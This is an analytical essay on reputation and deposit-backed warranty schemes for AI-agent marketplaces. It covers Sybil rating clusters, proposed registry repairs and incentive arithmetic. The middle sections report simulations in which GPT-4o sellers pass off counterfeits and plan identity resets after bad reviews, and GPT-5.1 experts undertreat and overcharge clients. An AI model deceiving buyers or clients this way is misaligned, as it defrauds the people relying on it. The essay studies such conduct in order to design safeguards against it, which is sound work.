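Honest ratings can distort an average too, because the standard doesn't specify what the number means. Reviewers have entered scores out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. If an agent has nine ratings of 95 and someone enters a 1 to mean "yes, I vouch for it", the average falls to 85.6.

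Under the standard, readers are expected to choose which reviewers to count, and it includes a warning against averaging every rating. Some services already do this. For example, Quicknode gives less weight to accounts with little history. But a screening agent that has never heard of the reviewers must decide whether to trust them, just as it had to with the supplier.

### Reviewers with the same first funder

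A new blockchain account needs money to pay network fees, and the ledger shows which account first sent it money. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back through earlier accounts. They flagged reviewers who shared an original funding account as Sybil identities and removed their ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
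| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and the study doesn't describe any step to exclude exchanges. A company that gives new users a small starting balance would create the same pattern. The method also misses mimics who fund each account from a different source. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be lower or higher than the table shows.

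Some groups' behaviour is hard to explain as coincidence, though. In a separate check of reviewers funded through a smart contract, the researchers found 80 accounts on Base run by the same operator. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no transactions afterwards.

Some other groups may be rivals, or automated services that test agents from several accounts, rather than sellers praising themselves. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there, and most of their scores were 70. Among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings lowered the average by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and raised it by a median of 11 on Ethereum.

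Ethereum comes closest to the pattern expected of mimics. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents a buyer might hire, those with a valid registration file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. On Base, flagged reviewers rated nearly everything, including thousands of agents with no registration file.

A screening agent can discount a group's ratings without first deciding whether the group is dishonest. If one party runs 20 accounts, their ratings count as one opinion, just as ten articles copied from one source count as one confirmation.

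Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores. Little money was at stake in many cases. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70 in total and the average was $16.74. The researchers left out payments they couldn't assign to one agent, so any of these agents may have received more, and the median could be higher or lower once other agents with omitted payments are included. Fraud could look quite different once a good score is worth thousands of dollars.

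### Repairs to the ratings

Xiong and colleagues proposed several repairs, including requiring proof that the reviewer paid the agent, but did not build or test them. Reviewers could already attach proof of payment voluntarily, but on Base, 92.6% of ratings with a declared payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Most of the proofs matched real payments, almost all into a single shared escrow account, but the ledger didn't show which agent each payment was for. Either coordinated groups were making real payments, perhaps to themselves, or the funding test had flagged some genuine customers.

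A stricter registry could accept a rating only if the ledger shows a payment from the reviewer to the rated agent. A mimic could get around this rule by buying from itself through other accounts and getting most of the money back, much as Amazon sellers refund the reviewers they recruit. If a payment platform keeps 5%, forty sham purchases of $10 cost the mimic $20. That is far more than 11 cents, but a seller that expects large orders could afford it.

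Proof of payment would also expose more about honest customers. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 already creates a permanent public record of who dealt with whom. The paper proposes credentials that let an agent prove a particular claim, such as that a real person is behind it, without revealing its other information. Such a credential could work like the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted for online traders.

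Another fix is to replace the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out extreme scores. An attacker has to control about half the ratings to move a median to any value they choose. That protects an agent with a thousand honest ratings, but the average rated agent on Base had only 4.3, so five fake ratings, which cost less than two cents, would usually be enough. On two of the three blockchains, flagged reviewers also supply more than 90% of all ratings, so a median may simply reflect their scores.

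Requiring many ratings is weak protection for the same reason. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, gives full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings, which would cost $2.76 at the median cost on Base. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, so the registry could at least limit how much each reviewer's ratings count.

Xiong and colleagues would go further by limiting the influence of each funder or group of linked accounts and extending the ban on rating oneself to every account that shares the owner's source of funds. This would have stopped the crudest groups in their data. But enforcing it would give mimics a reason to use separate funders, and honest customers of the same exchange might have to share one vote.

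The last repair raises the cost of influencing a score as more comes to depend on it. Reviewers could put up money that they lose if a dispute goes against them, or ratings could be weighted by how much the reviewer has paid in the past. A fixed cost is weaker because a mimic can spread it over many sales. But weighting by payments would give large customers more influence, and deposits would require someone to judge the disputes.

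### Limiting what strangers can cost

*AgentValve* limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with unknown sellers at any one time, instead of identifying which ratings are genuine.

Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to the agents it knows. Suppose the household's agent trusts a neighbour's agent up to $50, and the neighbour's agent trusts an egg supplier up to $20. The household can pay that supplier only along this chain, so it can risk at most $20. If it pays $15, only $5 of the neighbour's trust in the supplier remains available until the household reports back. A positive or neutral report frees the $15 for later payments, and a negative one removes it permanently.

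If the supplier creates 10,000 fake customers that all vouch for it and for each other, the limit is still $20, because every chain from the household to a fake customer has to pass through the neighbour's link to the supplier.

Dishonest buyers could also attack the system by sending payments through honest agents and then complaining falsely to use up the trust between them. To get access to those agents' links, the buyers must first pay honest sellers and report the payments as satisfactory. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the attackers have paid. If chains are limited to four links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents.

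The researchers tested a prototype on a network based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026, with up to 10,000 fake identities. Losses to the attackers stayed within the limit, but that limit follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is small for a large order but would be a noticeable part of a 70-cent one.

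The system needs someone to choose a starting set of agents that everyone accepts as honest. New sellers can get their first link by paying one of these agents, which is another way of charging newcomers for the risk that they are cheats.

### Good service and good values

These repairs would make the registry a better record of past service. But proof of payment shows only that a customer bought eggs, and as with ordinary reviews, even real and satisfied customers may not know how the hens live.

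AgentValve has the same weakness, because it limits only losses that buyers notice. A household that likes its eggs may never notice that it was misled. It will then report that the deal went well, which frees the trust for the mimic's next sale.

Ratings can carry labels such as "quality" or "safety", so a reviewer could add an "animal welfare" label. That rating would help if the reviewer had visited the supplier's barns, but most customers would be guessing, probably based on the supplier's own description.

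A good record may not even belong to the supplier that earned it, because an owner can sell a registration with its ratings attached.

The registry could still make stated values somewhat more informative. A registration file is the same for every reader, so a supplier can't use it to promise welfare to one household and low prices to another. Where the whole file is on the ledger, as for most agents on BNB Smart Chain, every change is public, and any agent that read the history could see if a supplier rewrote its values whenever demand shifted. But a supplier could still make different promises in private conversations, and a file on an ordinary website can be changed without leaving a record.

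The validation registry might do more if it starts running. Its designers made it mainly for computing tasks, but the draft also allows for trusted judges, and an animal welfare inspector could act as one. The supplier couldn't alter or delete the inspector's verdict, though the household would still need to know whether the inspector visits without warning and who pays for the visits.

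## Claims backed by a forfeitable deposit

Finding cages in a supplier's barns deters other mimics only if the supplier loses something as a result. A warrant fixes that loss in advance, because the supplier has already handed over the deposit and can't recover it by coming back under a new name. A commune's rules burdened sincere members too, but a truthful supplier gets its deposit back, so it gives up little more than the use of its money for a while.

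### Payoffs in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose the quality it produced and the quality it advertised. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the platform's fixed price and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. In some runs, sellers could also attach a warrant, which required a deposit of 8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and received the deposit if the claim was false.

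| What the seller makes and advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised as high | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, advertised as low | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | 6 | −4 |
| The same with a warrant, after a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false warranted claims, a seller who makes one earns on average

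**6 − 8p**

An honest high-quality sale earns 4 and lying earns 6 − 8p, so lying earns less than honesty when p is above one quarter.

That threshold compares one fake sale with one honest sale. But each seller also had a production budget of 18 per round, and a high-quality unit cost 4 to make while a low-quality one cost 2. A seller could make either nine fakes or four high-quality units and one low-quality unit sold honestly. The honest mix earns 17 and the nine fakes earn 54 − 72p, so faking earns less only when p is above about 0.51. If cheating also lets a seller produce more, buyers therefore have to catch about half of the false claims to make it less profitable than honesty.

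Catching them should be easy in this market, because buyers know what they received and a successful challenge earns 7 after the fee. Even an unsure buyer would gain on average by challenging if it saw more than a one-in-eight chance that the seller had lied.

A deposit deters only sellers who post one, so a cheat can skip it and keep its 6 if buyers accept claims without warrants. If buyers refuse every claim of high quality that has no warrant, honest sellers attach warrants, since they get the deposit back, and a cheat either finds no buyer or loses 2 on each sale. Lei and colleagues show that this outcome is stable.

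### Fewer counterfeits, but no sign of forfeited deposits

The table gives averages per run, over five runs of each kind.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales (low quality sold as high) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total utility | 776 | 1,485 |

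With warrants, counterfeits fell from 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides earned more. But the profit of 1,625 exactly matches what these sales would earn if no seller forfeited a deposit, so the 14 remaining counterfeits apparently went unpunished, either because sellers didn't attach a warrant or because buyers didn't challenge them.

Buyers also had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, including the counterfeits, so bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have sold only counterfeits in both markets, and without warrants even where it could offer them. The agents were more honest than that. The experiment is evidence that AI sellers behave better when they can offer warrants, but it didn't test whether a buyer's agent can use warrants to screen out mimics.

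The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In another set of runs with ratings alone, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits. When the researchers let sellers message each other and opened the conversation with bad economic news, the average was below 10, even without warrants. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A newer model might find sooner that it can cheat without posting a deposit.

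Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in a ratings-only market about their plans. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, the sellers always chose to switch to low quality. When asked to imagine a record full of bad reviews, they chose to re-enter under a new identity 63.4% of the time. The questions were rather leading, since the researchers gave higher profit as the reason to switch in the first and told every seller that it had committed fraud in the second. Still, sellers did reset their identities in about 11 of the 100 decisions in each run. A deposit should help in both situations, because the platform still holds the money in the last round and after a change of name. However, the researchers didn't ask these questions of sellers who could offer warrants.

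Warrants cut counterfeits from 7.4 to none when the bad news was higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was urgent debts. When it was a price war, they cut counterfeits only from 9.8 to 8.0. Lei and colleagues suggest that this is because a price war reduces the profit on honest sales. But the platform fixed all prices, so the message changed nobody's payoffs and seems to have influenced the sellers only through what it said.

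### What human buyers paid for certainty

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that deposits limited deception by AI sellers in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales. A working paper by the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives a fuller account of a market of the same size with scripted sellers. One seller always cheated, one always sold good products under warrant, and one began cheating after two honest rounds. Scripted sellers can't be deterred, so the working paper is better evidence about buyers than about sellers.

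Each buyer saw seven products per round and could buy up to three. Listings with a warrant sold about 0.31 more units than those without, and warranted products made their first sale about three rounds earlier. Some of this difference may be due to the sellers' records, because the seller that was always honest also always offered a warrant.

Buyers nevertheless ended up worse off than in the market without warrants. A warranted product cost 12 instead of 10, and buyers had no extra money, so total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims, perhaps hoping to win the deposit, and lost their fee. The draft reports fewer false claims in the market with warrants but notes that this result still needs statistical testing.

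The deposit was again 8, but cheating saved more, since a good product cost 6 to make and a bad one cost 2. An honest warranted sale earned 6 and a dishonest one earned 10 − 8p, where p is the share of false claims that buyers successfully challenged. Lying therefore earned less than honesty only when p was above one half. In both markets, the threshold for a single sale is the amount a seller saves by making the worse product, divided by the deposit.

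### AI experts whose clients can't judge the work

Buyers in these markets found out what they had bought, but a household may never learn how its hens lived. Economists call a product or service a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, as with many repairs and medical treatments. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as both experts and clients. Each client had a minor or a serious problem and didn't know which. An expert diagnosed it, then gave either a cheap treatment that cured only minor problems or an expensive one that cured both. The expert also chose which treatment to bill for.

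The researchers compared three sets of rules. With no institution, experts could do as they liked. Under *verifiability*, clients could see which treatment they got, so an expert couldn't bill for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. Under *liability*, an expert had to cure the problem.

In one-off markets, experts with no special instructions planned to give everyone the cheap treatment whenever the rules allowed it, and to charge the higher price for it if they could. Clients stayed away when neither verifiability nor liability applied. Under verifiability, all clients hired an expert, although the prices gave experts a reason to leave serious problems uncured. Under liability, all clients hired an expert and got a cure, but the experts still overcharged them.

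Liability in this simulation was a rule the experts could not break, rather than a penalty for breaking it. The simulation therefore shows what a perfectly enforced guarantee could achieve, and a deposit would probably achieve less. The experts also kept cheating on the bill, which the guarantee didn't cover.

Verifiability had a surprising effect when the agents played for 16 rounds. The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade each market achieved when clients couldn't recognise individual experts. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment with nearly the same set-up.

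| Experts and clients | No institution | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 34% |
| AI agents, experts with no stated objective | 47% | 9% |
| AI agents, experts told to maximise their own payoff | 50% | 20% |

People benefited from seeing the treatment, but the AI agents did worse. The AI clients chose mainly by price and didn't work out which treatment would earn the expert more at those prices. Warrants could fail in a similar way if a buyer's agent sees that a claim has no deposit behind it and buys anyway because the price is low.

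Telling the experts to maximise the combined payoff of both sides nearly eliminated fraud. But those experts set prices so low that they lost money on average when no institution was in place, and few owners would therefore choose that instruction.

### From a value to a claim someone can judge

A deposit can't back the claim "We care about animal welfare" because two fair judges could visit the same barn and disagree, and the supplier could always reply that it cares but has had a difficult year. If no challenge can succeed, p is zero and no deposit, however large, will deter anyone.

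Suppose the supplier instead promises that no farm supplying it uses cages, and that inspectors may visit without notice. A judge then only has to determine whether the farms use cages. If cages would save the supplier 1,000 a year and inspectors catch one false claim in ten each year, the deposit must exceed 10,000. If they catch half, it only has to exceed 2,000.

Setting the deposit requires an estimate of how many false claims go unnoticed. The platform that Yang and colleagues simulated learned of false claims only through complaints, so they had to assume how much less likely misled buyers are to complain about a seller with a better reputation. A platform could get a real estimate by inspecting randomly chosen barns, including those with no complaints.

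Sellers on eBay could write in a listing that part of the price would go to charity, or they could use the Giving Works programme, which made the donation verifiable. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, in *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?*, studied listings from March 2005 to May 2006. Listings with unverifiable promises were less likely to sell, but fetched higher prices when they did. Sellers who made these promises also had lower quality ratings than sellers who made verifiable donations. Both kinds of promise became much more common after Hurricane Katrina. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, buyers didn't favour unverified promises when verified ones were available, and sellers soon moved away from them.

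A promise that buyers can check can displace an unbacked one when they see the two side by side. But animal welfare is harder to check than a donation, because no single document proves that hens live well the way a receipt proves that a donation was made.

The promise about cages also leaves out most of what "animal welfare" covers, such as crowding, beak trimming and what the supplier does when disease breaks out. The household may have wanted a supplier with matching values because it couldn't list every situation in advance. The narrow promise can also penalize the wrong supplier, since a careful farmer who puts an injured hen in a small cage for three days has broken it. An exception for injured hens would protect that farmer, but it would also give a mimic an excuse for caging healthy ones.

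The deposit also doesn't show the supplier's motives. Posting it suggests that the supplier expects inspectors to find no cages, whether it avoids cages out of concern for hens or because its buildings have no room for them. That may be all the household needs to know when buying a box of eggs. In a long collaboration, where the other party will have to make decisions that nobody foresaw, motives matter more and a deposit is less helpful.

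### Judges and challengers

A perfect "oracle" judged every challenge in the scripted market. The researchers' design called for a jury of platform users, but they used the oracle to test warrants under ideal conditions. A real judge will make mistakes and may have its own interests. An inspector paid by suppliers has the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe had. Under the working paper's design, the platform keeps the challenge fees, so it would earn more if there were more disputes.

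The judge's mistakes also make false challenges profitable. With a deposit of 8 and a fee of 1, a buyer gains on average by challenging a claim they know is true if the judge wrongly upholds more than one in eight such challenges. Raising the fee to 4 would prevent this unless the judge wrongly upheld more than half of them. But a buyer who had been cheated would then need to be at least 50% sure of winning for a challenge to be worthwhile.

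Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert for "truth bounties", which are deposits on published claims. Arbel and Gilbert suggest a challenge fee of less than 10% of the deposit, with a minimum, and a period of perhaps a year in which anyone can challenge the claim. At a fee of 5%, false challenges are unprofitable only if the judge wrongly upholds fewer than one in twenty of them. A judge could probably be that accurate about a claim concerning cages, but not about a claim to be "caring".

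The household is unlikely to challenge anyone because it never sees the barn, but the deposit can reward someone who does see it. Suppose an animal welfare group spends 200 on each unannounced visit and receives the 10,000 deposit if it finds cages. The group breaks even if one visit in fifty succeeds. A farm worker who already knows about the cages could bring a challenge by paying only the fee.

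A supplier that expects to be exposed could have a friend challenge it first, win the deposit and hand it back. If half of every forfeited deposit went to a charity that the supplier doesn't control, the supplier could recover at most half of its deposit this way.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it cheaper to enforce contracts and verify identities. An agent could file a challenge or review months of barn footage at little cost, but someone still has to make sure the cameras cover the whole farm.

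Harper and Bambauer note that people may find a false claim more credible when the speaker has put money behind it, so a warrant can help a liar until a challenge succeeds. A screening agent should ask whether anyone has inspected the farm since the supplier posted the deposit, because a deposit that has survived ten surprise inspections is much better evidence than an untested one.

### The burden on small, honest suppliers

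Truthful suppliers usually get their deposit back, but they must first raise the money. If borrowing costs 8% a year, a deposit of 10,000 costs 800 a year in interest. A 1% chance of losing it through a judge's mistake adds an expected loss of 100. A small cage-free farm that would earn an extra 500 a year from the promise would lose money by making it.

A large chain could easily afford the same deposit, which might be too small to keep it honest. If using cages would save the chain 5,000 a year and inspectors catch one false claim in ten, the chain expects to lose only 1,000 of its 10,000 deposit by lying.

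A better rule would scale the deposit to what the supplier could gain by cheating. The chain would then have to post more than 50,000. If cages would save the small farm 500 a year, it would need to post just over 5,000, which would cost it about 450 a year, so the promise would barely pay. Scaling also stops a mimic from showing one small deposit to thousands of buyers. In TruthMarketTwin, each warranted unit had its own deposit.

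A farm that can't borrow 5,000 would still be shut out. An insurer could inspect the farm, then post the deposit in return for a yearly fee. Unlike a certifier that only collects fees, the insurer would lose its own money if it vouched for a mimic.

### Keeping the promise and neglecting the hens

A supplier can remove its cages and crowd the hens onto a barn floor instead. It then keeps its deposit because its claim is true, much as Erlei and Meub's experts cured every client but overcharged them. If the promise covers only the farms it pays directly, the supplier could also buy eggs from a wholesaler that buys from farms with cages.

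The buyer can ask for more promises, such as a limit on the number of hens per square metre and a list of every farm in the supply chain. Each promise needs its own inspection, and the supplier may pay for it by cutting back on something no promise covers, such as vet visits.

A promise about results covers more of what a supplier does. If a supplier guarantees that no more than 5% of its hens will die in a year, it has to avoid crowding, disease and neglect. But an honest farm could lose its deposit because of a bird flu outbreak, and a farm can keep its death rate low even if its hens live miserably.

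Another option is not to tell the supplier in advance which standards will be checked. Suppose it promises to meet 20 published standards, and the inspector picks three at random on the day of the visit. A supplier that ignores five of the 20 then has about a 60% chance of failing. Inspections stay cheap, and the supplier has a reason to meet all 20 standards, though this gives it no reason to do anything for its hens that isn't on the list.
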